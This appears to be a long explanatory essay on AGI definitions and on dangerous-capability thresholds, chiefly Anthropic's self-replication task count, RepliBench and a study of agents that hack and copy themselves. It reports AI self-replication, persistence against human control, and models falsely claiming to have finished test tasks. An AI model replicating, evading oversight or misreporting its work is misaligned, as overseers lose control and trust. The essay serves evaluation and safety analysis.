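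GPT-4 scored zero in four domains, and GPT-5 in only one, long-term memory storage. Neither could keep what it learned in one conversation for use in the next. Both also scored zero on avoiding hallucinations (confident false statements), which is worth four of the ten points for memory retrieval. A third of the 30-point rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5 came from vision and hearing, because GPT-4 could not process images or sound in these tests.

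### Scores since GPT-5

In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' project page still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model*, from November 2026, also takes its scores from the original table. The 57% score is more than a year old and is weak evidence of what current models can do.

Other evidence shows large but uneven progress. The research group Epoch AI combines 41 benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It put GPT-4 at 126 in March 2023, Gemini 3 Pro at 153 in November 2025 and Claude Fable 5 at 162 in June 2026. These scores are not percentages and cannot be converted into AGI scores. AGI Society lists GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, but at 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of complex professional tasks, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which is closer to office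 work.

Long-term memory would be the hardest domain to grade today, because a grader would have to decide whether a system that saves its own notes has a memory. Up to ten points depend on that decision. Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that cover a weakness with a strength, such as rereading a very long transcript instead of remembering it, or searching the web instead of recalling a fact. They regard these workarounds as brittle and expensive, but Astra did far better on unfamiliar games when its setup preserved its reasoning between moves.

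Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, went through the missing points domain by domain. On SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, against a human average of 88.9%. On MindCube, which tests whether a model can keep track of where things are, GPT-4o scored 38.8% and GPT-5 59.7%. Khoja and Hiscott expected ordinary engineering to close most such gaps, but thought long-term memory needed a breakthrough, perhaps on the scale of the first reasoning models. Khoja, who also co-authored the definition, gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030.

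### What the average hides

At 100%, the averaging rule is the same as an "all ten" rule, because a system can only get full marks by having every ability. This makes it a very strict definition of AGI. Lower thresholds are a problem because they allow weak or missing abilities. At 95%, the threshold in Khoja's forecast, a system can score as low as 50% in one domain. At 90% it can lack one domain entirely, and at 57% it can lack four.

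A score of 57% also gives very little information about which abilities a system has. If each domain earns a whole number of points from zero to ten, about 800 million different profiles, including GPT-5's, add up to 57.

Hendrycks and colleagues raise the same objection. They warn that a system scoring 90% overall but zero on memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that the framework still treats intelligence as a flat checklist. A system that scores 90% on speed and zero on memory storage earns nine points for its speed, although Reynolds doubts that anything unable to retain new information is generally intelligent. Khoja and Hiscott write that a full system is arguably only as strong as its weakest link. GPT-5 would score zero by that standard, which conflicts with their description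 of it as roughly halfway to AGI.

The weights inside the domains matter too. Planning is worth one point out of 100, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly, while a natural-sounding voice is worth three. Hendrycks and colleagues say that other weights could be reasonable. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) draws on the same psychological theory but gives half of its generality score to sensing and movement. A system with perfect reasoning and no ability to act physically would get only 50% on that score. It would lose no points for this under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, which deliberately excludes physical skills.

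### Penalising the weakest ability

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, keeps the ten domains but changes how to combine them. The method uses the generalised mean, a family of averages with one adjustable number, p:

M_p = ((1/n) × (x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + ... + xₙᵖ))^(1/p)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the n scores. When p = 1, the result is the ordinary average. Lowering p gives the weakest scores more influence, and when p is very negative the result is almost exactly the weakest score, which works like an "all" rule. When p is very large, the result is almost exactly the strongest score, like an "any one" rule. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but as p approaches zero the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the scores.

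Suppose a system scores 100% in nine domains and zero in the tenth. The family then gives the following results:

| Value of p | Type of mean | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Very large | Strongest ability | 100% |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 95% |
| 1 | Average | 90% |
| 0.5 | Between average and geometric mean | 81% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 0% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0% |
| Very negative | Weakest ability | 0% |

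Fourati's "coherence" score is the average height of the curve as p runs from −1 to 1, so it mixes lenient and strict versions. Fourati applied it to the domain scores for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

| Model | Average (p = 1) | p = 0.5 | Geometric mean (p = 0) | Harmonic mean (p = −1) | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 24% |

Fourati's average for GPT-5 is one point higher than the published 57%, and his geometric mean is 16%. The geometric mean would normally be zero, because it multiplies the scores together and GPT-5 has a zero for memory storage. Fourati avoids this by replacing each zero with one millionth of full marks. That value has nothing to do with GPT-5's performance, but it changes the result considerably. The geometric mean would be about 31% with one thousandth and about 8% with one billionth.

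The coherence score is also extremely sensitive to small changes in very weak abilities. If GPT-5's memory storage rose from zero to 1%, its average would rise by a tenth of a point, but its coherence score would jump from 24% to about 36%. Fourati simulates a "GPT-6" with 30% for memory storage and no other improvement. Its average is only three points higher than GPT-5's, but its coherence score is about 55%. A grader's uncertain decision about whether a memory feature deserves any credit could therefore more than double the coherence score.

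Fourati argues that the coherence score is more realistic because GPT-5's 24% is closer than 58% to the 10% and 18% that versions of GPT-5 scored on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual reasoning puzzles. This is weak support because the percentage on a puzzle benchmark depends on how hard its designers made the puzzles, so we have no reason to expect it to equal a score for general intelligence.

Fourati's other, more useful example applies the same method to 17 benchmarks on which Google had compared four models. GPT-5.1 has a higher ordinary average than Claude Sonnet 4.5 (58.2% to 56.5%) but a lower harmonic mean (11% to 17%). Much of the gap in harmonic means comes from ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, where GPT-5.1 scored 3.5% and Claude 36.2%. That difference matters a great deal for operating a computer but hardly at all for help with mathematics.

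A stricter mean makes sense for measuring generality, but it can be a worse warning of danger than the plain average. The system with perfect scores in nine domains and no long-term memory has a coherence score of just under 40%, so it would rank below a system that scores 40% in every domain, even though it is surely more dangerous.

### "A wide range" and "most"

Other definitions of AGI do not specify how many abilities are enough. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" (2023) separates breadth from skill. According to Todd's *Do we already have AGI?*, its "competent" level requires a system to match the median skilled human across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and its "expert" level requires the 90th percentile. The tasks include metacognitive ones, which involve thinking about one's own thinking, such as planning and self-evaluation. A 2025 update placed current systems at "emerging",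 below "competent".

The DeepMind framework sets a precise pass mark for each task but leaves open what share of tasks a system must pass and whether some are mandatory. As a k-of-n rule, it specifies neither k nor n. Leaving these open is more candid than picking a number without a reason, but two people who agree on every test result can still disagree about whether a system is AGI. Google DeepMind has since split its assessment into ten cognitive dimensions, according to *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* (吴, 2026), a Chinese article on the AGI announcements of September 2026.

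OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" suggests more than half, but the charter does not specify whether to count occupations, hours or wages. If AI outperformed people at nearly all office work but no manual work, the answer might depend on that choice. The choice has had legal consequences. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that an October 2025 agreement with Microsoft tied some of Microsoft's rights to the arrival of AGI and required an expert panel to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached it.

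The charter's standard is also a poor guide to danger, since hardly anyone is paid to make pathogens more infectious. A system could do most of the world's paid work without that ability, or have it and be unable to do office work.

### Do AI abilities rise together?

The best defence of a single score is the considerable evidence that AI abilities tend to rise together.

Researchers look for such patterns with factor analysis and a related method, principal component analysis. Both methods take a table of models' scores on many benchmarks and search for a few underlying scales that account for most of the variation. If a single scale accounts for nearly all of it, one number summarizes each model well. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that "general intelligence" in psychology describes this kind of correlation between abilities, not simply how many abilities someone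 has.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applied principal component analysis to the data behind its capabilities index. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) ran similar analyses on other collections of benchmark scores. *CogBattery* (2026) used tasks from human psychology instead.

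| Analysis | Data | Variation explained by the first factor | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Benchmarks from a set of 39 | About half | A borderline second factor |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 models, 10 benchmarks | 75% | No further factor |
| *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* | A large collection of benchmark responses | Almost 70% | Up to two further factors |
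| Krakauer | 19 models, 5 benchmarks | 90% | A second factor with 7% |
| *CogBattery* | 54 models, psychological tasks | 39% | A second factor |

The choice of tests probably explains a lot of the differences. Five popular benchmarks can easily overlap, so Krakauer's 90% should not be read as a general result. Even Krakauer found almost no correlation between HumanEval, a programming test, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. In *CogBattery* the first factor is much weaker, although it still rises with model size. *CogBattery* found only one factor when it used a shorter list of 12 measures.

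*CogBattery* also casts doubt on borrowing the ten domains from human psychology. Psychologists grouped abilities by how scores correlate in people, but scores can correlate differently in AI models. Scores on working-memory tasks had a correlation of 0.32 in people but 0.08 in models. For another pair of tasks, the correlation was 0.06 in people and 0.44 in models. A domain that makes sense for humans may therefore combine AI abilities that are only weakly related.

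Differences in release date inflate some of the correlations. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 between those from the same category. But Epoch AI notes that models released years apart differ on almost any task, so comparing old models with new ones makes abilities look more closely linked than they are among models of the same age. This is a serious problem for anyone choosing between two current models, but less so for a developer who wants to know whether the next generation will be more capable in every area, since new generations usually have been.

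Even when the general factor explains a high percentage of the variation in scores, a model's score on a particular test can be far from the score predicted from that factor. These analyses measure variation as variance, and the typical spread of scores is its square root. If the factor explains 75% of the variance on a test, the remaining spread is √0.25, or half, of the original. So if models typically differ from the average by 10 points on that test, predictions based on their general scores would typically be off by about 5 points. If the factor explains only half of the variance, as in Epoch AI's analysis, they would be off by about 7 points.

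### Which abilities are left over

In Epoch AI's data, the second factor mainly separates agentic tasks from vision and advanced mathematics. Agentic tasks require a model to work through many steps by itself, for example by operating a computer. Epoch AI called the factor "Claudiness" because Claude models from 2024 and 2025 scored high on it and several OpenAI models scored low. The factor was only borderline significant, but it matches what Anthropic was trying to build.

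Epoch AI offers two explanations for the general factor. The "deep" explanation is that a single underlying ability drives performance on all tasks, so improving it improves everything. The "contingent" explanation is that the abilities are separate but rise together because developers work to improve all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch AI treats the Claude pattern as a little evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on coding agents did not make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. If the contingent explanation is right, a general score predicts dangerous abilities only while developers keep improving those abilities along with the rest. The prediction could fail if a company filtered dangerous biology out of a model's training data, or if someone trained a mediocre model specifically for cyberattacks.

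The leftover variation does seem to include at least one ability relevant to harm, which is operating a computer through a long series of steps. A model that can do this is better equipped to attack a network than one that can only answer questions about networks. The evidence is thinner for biology. None of the benchmarks with the largest weights in Epoch AI's two factors specifically tests virology or breaking into computers, so its analysis cannot show how closely those abilities follow the general score.

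Hendrycks and colleagues do not present their score as a danger threshold. They define AGI separately from "pandemic AI", which can engineer and produce new pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, and "cyberwarfare AI", which can carry out complex attacks on critical infrastructure. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI.

Under these weights, a dangerous system could arrive before AGI. A system that works only with text and has no long-term memory could still get full marks for knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, reasoning and memory retrieval, which total 50 points. The text-based parts of working memory and speed would add another five. Its AGI score would be 55%, below GPT-5's 57%, although it would reason better and never invent facts. Much of the work of breaking into a computer network involves reading and writing text, so this system might be far better at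 it than GPT-5 despite its slightly lower score.

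## Anthropic's 2023 replication threshold: three of five tasks

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework, took effect on 19 September 2023. It used a task count to test for danger, and a positive result could oblige Anthropic to stop training its models. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels (Anthropic, 2023). Claude 2, the company's best model at the time, was at ASL-2 because it showed early signs of dangerous abilities but did not yet pose a significant risk of catastrophe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

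A model belonged at ASL-3, with stricter safeguards, if it did at least one of two things:

- substantially raise the risk that someone deliberately causes a catastrophe, compared with what search engines and textbooks already make possible;
- show early signs of autonomous replication.

ARC Evals, which later became METR, advised Anthropic on the replication tests. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, by its researchers Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, describes autonomous replication as a cluster of abilities that let an AI agent acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new problems it meets in the wild.

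At ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) well enough that criminals and terrorists were unlikely to steal them. Before releasing the model, Anthropic also had to have leading experts try, and fail, to get the model's help in causing a catastrophe. Anthropic promised to pause if these safeguards were not ready in time.

The "at least one of two" rule is sensible because each condition is a separate route to catastrophe. Its weakness is that both conditions lead to the same safeguards. Most of the release safeguards deal with customers who want to build weapons or attack computers, and they would do less about a model that copies itself. With only two conditions, though, it is easy to see which one was met.

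The misuse condition had no numerical test yet, because Anthropic was still working out threat models with biosecurity experts. But the main text defined early signs of replication as a "50% aggregate success rate" on tasks in an appendix.

### Five placeholder tasks

The appendix listed five tasks as examples and placeholders, and Anthropic was almost certain it would change them substantially. Each was meant to take a competent but not world-class expert two to eight hours. Anthropic called the tasks simpler precursors to replication and did not assign them to particular stages, so the right-hand column below gives only the closest match.

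| Task | Closest part of replication |
|---|---|
| Impersonate an online service | Getting resources by deception |
| Write a self-spreading program | Making copies |
| Fine-tune (retrain) a freely available AI model | Working with AI models |
| Exploit a flawed server | Getting into other computers |
| Add a feature to a software library | General programming |

Anthropic wanted to test what a model could do at its best. The testers would use a version trained not to refuse and allow it up to about $1,000 of computing per attempt, roughly the cost of eight hours of an expert's time. Someone would also read the records of failed attempts to check whether the test setup was at fault.

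A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. It met the threshold if it passed at least half of the five tasks, which meant at least three.

Anthropic chose the 10% figure because it expected that developers could easily raise a model's success rate from 10% to something much higher. That is plausible, and it matters most if someone steals the model and has months to work on it. Anthropic chose the 50% figure to be cautious, so that a model would reach the threshold before it became dangerous.

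Anthropic intended the three-of-five threshold to be reached at about a sixth of the dangerous level of "effective compute", which is the computing used in training, adjusted for better methods. It planned to test after every fourfold increase, so a model that fell just short of the threshold at one test would be at about two-thirds of the dangerous level at the next. The plan is sound if the sixfold margin is real, but Anthropic gave no calculation to show that three of five tasks corresponds to it.

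Only one of the five tasks involves copying anything. A model can fail it and still meet the threshold by passing three or all four of the others:

C(4,3) + C(4,4) = 4 + 1 = 5

Five of the 16 passing profiles omit the self-spreading program. In one of them, the model fine-tunes another model, breaks into the flawed server and adds the library feature. Five failing profiles include the self-spreading program, but in these the model passes at most one other task.

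Even the self-spreading program does not fully replicate the model. Its copies contain the software that runs an AI agent but send their requests to Anthropic's servers, so the weights are never copied. Anthropic could stop the copies by cutting off their access. A model could pass all five tasks without showing that it can obtain or run its own weights. This gap matters less in the case of theft, the scenario that most worried Anthropic at ASL-3, because the thief would already have the weights.

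The best defence of the count is that ASL-3 did not require a model that could replicate in the real world. Anthropic wrote that an ASL-3 model would be unlikely to survive there or to get past even simple security, and it reserved real-world replication for its early guess at ASL-4. A model that completes any three of these tasks unattended has the persistence and technical skill that replication needs, so it is reasonable to examine it more closely. Passing three of five tasks is decent evidence of general autonomy but much weaker evidence of self-replication, which is what Anthropic claimed to measure.

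### The effect of ten tries

A model that succeeds at a task 10% of the time has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of passing it at least once in ten tries. If it has the same success rate on all five tasks, gets ten tries at each, and the tasks are independent, it has a 77% chance of passing at least three.

| Success rate per try, on every task | Chance of passing one task | Chance of meeting the threshold |
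|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 18% | 5% |
| 5% | 40% | 32% |
| 10% | 65% | 77% |
| 20% | 89% | 99% |

So two teams testing the same 10% model would reach different verdicts 36% of the time. The rule is fairly dependable at 2% and at 20%, but not in between, and an improving model has to pass through that range.

Anthropic also promised to test every three months, to take account of better tools and fine-tuning. A model that stays at 5% has a 32% chance of setting off the alarm in each test, and a 79% chance of setting it off at least once in four tests. This is tolerable for a warning system because repeated testing makes a missed alarm less likely, but it means the date of the alarm depends partly on luck.

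The main text and the appendix also give different rules. The main text's "50% aggregate success rate" most naturally means that half of all attempts succeed, which would be 25 of 50 with ten tries at each of five tasks. Under the appendix's rule, three successes are enough if they fall on three different tasks.

The appendix's rule is always the easier one to meet. A model that passes only two tasks can have at most 20 successes, so any model with 25 must have passed at least three. But it can rank models oddly. Suppose System E succeeds once each at fine-tuning, the flawed server and the library feature, while System F succeeds every time at the self-spreading program and the flawed server but at nothing else. System E meets the threshold with 3 successes and System F misses it with 20, even though F is surely more worrying.

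When Anthropic tested Claude 3, it showed which rule it meant by counting the tasks that the model passed at least one time in ten.

### Definition or warning sign

A more serious ambiguity was whether the score defined ASL-3 or was only a warning. Anthropic used it in the main text to define early signs of replication, but in the appendix called the same tests "warning sign evaluations". If the score defines ASL-3, a model that reaches it is an ASL-3 model, whatever else anyone learns about it. If it is only a warning, Anthropic can investigate further and decide that the model is still at ASL-2.

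One reader of the policy asked Anthropic to reword the definition. If the test defines the ability, a model that fails because the testers set it up badly lacks the ability by definition.

The dispute grew in May 2024, when Anthropic published more details of its tests of Claude 3 Opus and called the three-of-five threshold a "yellow line". An Anthropic employee explained the term in the comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy*. A model that crosses a red line needs the next level of safeguards. Yellow-line tests are easier to run, and a model that fails them would also fail the red-line tests. If a model passes the yellow-line tests, Anthropic has to pause training and deployment until it adds the safeguards or shows with new tests that the model is below the red line.

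One critic thought Anthropic had quietly weakened its promise. The critic read the 2023 policy as making a model ASL-3 if it passed half of the tasks, and said that passing half now only led to more testing. The critic accepted that the old threshold might have been too low but wanted Anthropic to raise it by formal amendment. The critic did not allege a breach, since no model had reached the threshold.

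Another Anthropic employee replied that the difference was only in terminology, because a yellow line marks the score beyond which Anthropic can no longer rule out the dangerous ability. A third participant concluded from the text that the definition covered all precursors to replication that take an expert two to eight hours, and that the five tasks in the appendix were only a sample. In October 2024 the critic published a correction saying that the policy was ambiguous but did not contain the commitment in question. Anthropic replaced the threshold the same month and acknowledged that it had been unclear whether it could change the placeholder tasks without amending the policy.

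The correction was fair, but so was much of the complaint. The words "as defined by" are hard to read as describing only a warning. But the 2023 policy already included a procedure for tests that turned out to be too cautious. Anthropic had to pause training, analyse the model, write new tests and update the policy before continuing. An update needed the board's approval, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. The employee mentioned new tests when describing yellow lines, but not this approval. In practice, the dispute was largely about who had to agree before Anthropic could replace a test that a model had passed.

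Treating the five tasks as a sample also means the test can miss a model by chance. If a model can pass 60% of all tasks of this kind, it is over the 50% line. But if Anthropic draws five of those tasks at random, 32% of the time the model will be able to pass only two or fewer, and the test will miss it. The third participant similarly doubted that the sample was a good yellow line, because its tasks were not clearly easier than the class they came from. The lenient pass mark of one in ten restores some of the margin, but nobody showed how much.

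### Claude 3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet

Anthropic applied the rule to Claude 3 Opus, the largest model in a family it released in March 2024. Anthropic's *Model Card Claude 3* also describes count-based rules for biology and computer security, and all three rules are different.

| Area | Rule for an ASL-3 warning | Result for Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Replication | At least 3 of 5 tasks, each at least once in ten tries | Failed at least 3 |
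| Computer security | At least 2 of 6 classes of expert task, each at least once in five tries, and experts find the successful attempts impressive | 30% on one task, which did not impress the experts |
| Biology | Either a gain of more than 25% in non-experts' accuracy compared with Google, or a 25% jump over Claude 2.1 on one of two question sets | Neither |

The security rule combines a count with expert judgment, and the two must agree. The count alone is about as noisy as the replication rule. A model that succeeds 10% of the time in every class would reach two of six in 78% of evaluations, if the classes are independent. The experts' judgment protects against such lucky passes. The experts noted that Opus had needed substantial hints and that the task assumed an attacker had already reached the difficult last step. They could therefore explain why the 30% did not worry them, which would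 not be clear from a count alone, but outsiders have to trust their judgment.

Anthropic took two shortcuts when testing for replication. It sometimes gave the model an easier version of a task, reasoning that a model that failed the easy version would also fail the full one. It also sometimes stopped before ten tries, when the model repeatedly made no meaningful progress or further tries could not change the verdict. The first shortcut is sound for ruling an ability out, but the second is riskier, because a model with a true success rate of 10% fails five times in a row 59% of the time. Anthropic was therefore relying on its judgment of the attempts as well as on the count.

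Opus passed an easier version of the impersonation task, which left out registering a lookalike web address and setting up the service there. On the fine-tuning task, it retrained a smaller model but could not get training to work across several processors for the full-sized one. Anthropic concluded that Opus was "clearly below" the threshold.

Readers can learn little about which tasks Opus passed from the published result, "Failed at least 3 out of 5". It fits 16 of the 32 possible combinations of passes and failures, or 11 given that Opus failed at fine-tuning. The model card gives no separate result for the self-spreading program, the task closest to the danger, so readers can't tell whether Opus was capable of replication even though it missed the replication threshold.

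The model card's explanation of the failures partly supports counting tasks. Opus mostly failed because it gave up too soon, made things up, could not fix its errors and made simple mistakes. These weaknesses would hurt it on every task. If they were the main obstacle, models would tend to become capable of all five tasks at about the same time, and it would not matter much which three a model passed.

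Although Opus was "clearly below" the replication yellow line, Anthropic's teams estimated a roughly 30% chance that it would cross the line after three more months of work on getting better performance from it, with no further pretraining (the main phase of training). The estimate for computer security was 5%. One contributor to these estimates warned readers of *Anthropic reflections on our responsible scaling policy* not to put much confidence in the 30%, since it partly reflected uncertainty about what the next set of yellow lines would be. When a commenter asked at what percentage Anthropic would treat the line as already crossed, the contributor answered that no percentage would trigger a pause, because the yellow line was itself a buffer and the estimates were only meant to guide research. That is consistent with the policy, which counted what a model could do with known techniques,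 not with techniques that might be discovered later.

Anthropic was no longer using the five tasks by June 2024. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* explains that the new model had not used enough additional effective compute to require the full tests. Anthropic tested it anyway, but judged autonomy by automatically checking whether the model could write professional-standard code. On a similar internal test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 64% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus solved 38%. Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below its "thresholds of concern" for autonomy, but gave neither the threshold nor the score. A model above one of these thresholds would have gone to a council of company staff and outside experts.

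A long list of coding problems gives a less noisy result than five tasks and probably better measures the general competence behind them. But it doesn't test deception or copying, so it relies entirely on the assumption that those abilities rise with coding skill. Because no figures were published, outsiders were even less able to check the verdict than they had been for Opus.

### Replication by component

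In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *RepliBench*. It uses a version of fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts with a failure and traces what would have to happen to cause it. AISI identified four abilities that a model would need in order to replicate in the wild and divided them into smaller ones until each was concrete enough to test. This produced 20 evaluations, each a family of related tasks.

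| Component | What a model has to do | Results in spring 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Get its own weights out of a controlled environment | Failed against more realistic defences |
| Obtaining resources | Acquire money or computing | Good with cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency; failed identity checks completely |
| Replicating | Set itself up on new computers | Struggled |
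| Persisting | Keep running and avoid human control | Struggled to build lasting deployments from scratch |

AISI treats the components as a chain, so a model that fails any one of these tasks probably cannot replicate. AISI does not claim that a model that passes them all can replicate, since it might manage every step separately and still fail to put them together.

RepliBench found that the best of the seven models it tested had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 evaluations, but on only 9 in their hardest versions. A model can meet this standard with a single-try success rate of about 7%, so it is roughly as lenient as Anthropic's. Under a rule requiring half of the evaluations, the best model would have crossed the threshold on the ordinary versions but not on the hardest ones.

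The list of failing steps is more informative than either number. AISI concluded that models were held back by a few key tasks, such as passing identity checks, setting up lasting deployments and extracting well-defended weights. Knowing these tasks let AISI predict which obstacle would weaken next. Better image generators had come out since the tests, so it expected models to improve substantially at faking identity documents.

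However, an argument from failed steps is more sensitive than a task count to a single inaccurate test. AISI saw models claim to have finished tasks without doing anything, refuse after noticing that they were in a simulation, and skip parts that seemed ethically dubious. If a model fails a bottleneck task for one of these reasons, the conclusion that it cannot replicate is wrong, even if every other test is accurate.

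AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, covers 11 of the 20 evaluations and shows rapid progress. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on them, and by summer 2025 two models exceeded 60%. Models were still much better at the early stages, such as obtaining money and computing power, than at setting up copies and keeping them running, so a model could average 60% and still be seriously weak at the final stages. AISI also warned that the tests were simplified and that even a perfect score would not necessarily mean a model could replicate.

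An evaluation can also report a count or average alongside its components. *SOCK* (Raizada, Chavarria and colleagues, 2025) gives each model an overall score for self-replication and grades it separately on two scales, one for whether it makes working copies and one for whether the copies persist.

In May 2026, researchers at Palisade Research tested a whole replication sequence instead of its separate parts (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*). An AI agent had to break into a vulnerable computer and set up a working copy of a model there, along with the software that lets the model act. The copy could then do the same to another machine.

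| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 81% |

Anthropic has since released stronger models, so 81% is unlikely to be the current limit. An end-to-end test like this doesn't need a value of k, because the model either completes the sequence or does not.

It leaves out some of the steps in RepliBench, because Claude and GPT were copying the weights of Qwen, a Chinese model that anyone can download, and not their own. But Qwen itself doesn't need to steal well-defended weights, and one of the smaller Qwen models succeeded in 33% of attempts. A model that can break into a computer also doesn't need to pass an identity check to rent one. So two of the three obstacles that AISI named in 2025 do not apply to a freely available model that spreads by hacking. Naming the obstacles made it possible to notice this, but the example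 also shows that an obstacle on one route to replication may be irrelevant on another.

The remaining obstacle is persistence, and success against deliberately vulnerable machines is little evidence of how long copies would survive once defenders started removing them. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were less worried about AI getting out of control than about criminals who use AI agents to automate known hacking techniques. A criminal could restart copies that defenders shut down, so the model would not have to persist by itself.

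## How Anthropic replaced its task count with separate thresholds and written arguments

Anthropic dropped the three-of-five rule in October 2024, when version 2.0 of its policy turned the replication threshold into a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it further and speed up its work on stronger safeguards, but ASL-3 would no longer follow automatically. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic had wanted some threshold in place in 2023 while it worked out what the threats were. It later concluded that replication abilities at the level it had first chosen did not call for ASL-3. By that judgment, the old rule would have required ASL-3 unnecessarily for a model that passed three of the five tasks.

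Before version 2.0, "ASL-3" described both a kind of model and a set of safeguards. From version 2.0 on, it described only safeguards, and Anthropic set separate capability thresholds for different dangerous abilities. A model that could help with weapons therefore no longer had to have the same precautions as one that showed early signs of replication.

### From fixed tests to an affirmative case

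Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* replaced fixed tests with a requirement that Anthropic make an "affirmative case", meaning an argument that the model was far enough from each threshold. By May 2025, the policy allowed a model to stay at ASL-2 only if Anthropic could make that case. Otherwise the model needed ASL-3 safeguards.

This change made the policy more cautious in one respect. When Anthropic has to show that a model is safe enough, an inconclusive result leads to stronger safeguards, whereas in a task count it is a fail and leads to weaker ones. Anthropic reports that it has taken this approach when it could not tell whether models close to a threshold had crossed it. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025.

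Anthropic gave two reasons for abandoning fixed tests. Tests written in advance can miss new risks, or be triggered well before a model reaches the level that matters. Its most accurate tests also changed so often that asking the board to approve each set beforehand was impractical. Anthropic also dropped the sixfold safety margin, because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to determine how large a margin should be.

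Anthropic also published a list of its breaches of the 2023 policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and it had replaced the placeholder tasks, though the policy did not clearly allow this. It had left basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model out of some evaluations, and had not designed those in one area around the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that none of this had put safety at much risk and concluded that it needed more flexibility.

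The list can equally support the opposite conclusion. These lapses, including a deadline missed by three days, came to light because the 2023 policy was specific, and a promise to make a good argument is much harder to breach.

### One research threshold, then two, then one

Version 2.0 also added a threshold for AI that can significantly advance AI development. Anthropic worried that such a system could lead to progress too fast for anyone to evaluate. In March 2025 it split this threshold in two. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary published by the research organisation GovAI, give the two definitions:

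- **AI R&D-4:** a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic.
- **AI R&D-5:** a model could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling", the combined growth of computing and better methods.

The split makes sense because neither ability guarantees the other. A model could replace junior researchers without speeding up progress much if the company was short of computing power. Progress could also speed up sharply while people still did part of every job.

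In the same update, Anthropic stopped promising to define the tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below. It explained that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". A level, like a task count, treats models with different abilities as equivalent.

By February 2026, AI R&D-4 had become difficult to rule out. Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed that threshold, but wrote that ruling it out with confidence required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, version 3.0 of its policy replaced both research thresholds with one, close to the old AI R&D-5. A model would cross the new threshold if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one.

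Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic also dropped its commitment to write an affirmative case at AI R&D-4 explaining how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The timing invites suspicion, since the lower threshold disappeared just as Anthropic was finding it hard to stay below it. But they also describe a perverse incentive in the old policy. Because crossing a threshold could oblige Anthropic to adopt very expensive safeguards or pause, the company had a reason not to admit that a model had crossed it.

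Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, developers with weaker safeguards would set the pace. Every three to six months, it now publishes a Risk Report explaining how its models' abilities, the possible pathways to harm and its safeguards fit together. It recommends that developers of highly capable models make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become significantly more likely.

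### The current thresholds

Version 3.4 has four thresholds. It took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December.

| Threshold | What meets it | Main measures Anthropic plans |
|---|---|---|
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Significant help for people with basic technical training to make and use one | Keep or improve ASL-3 protections |
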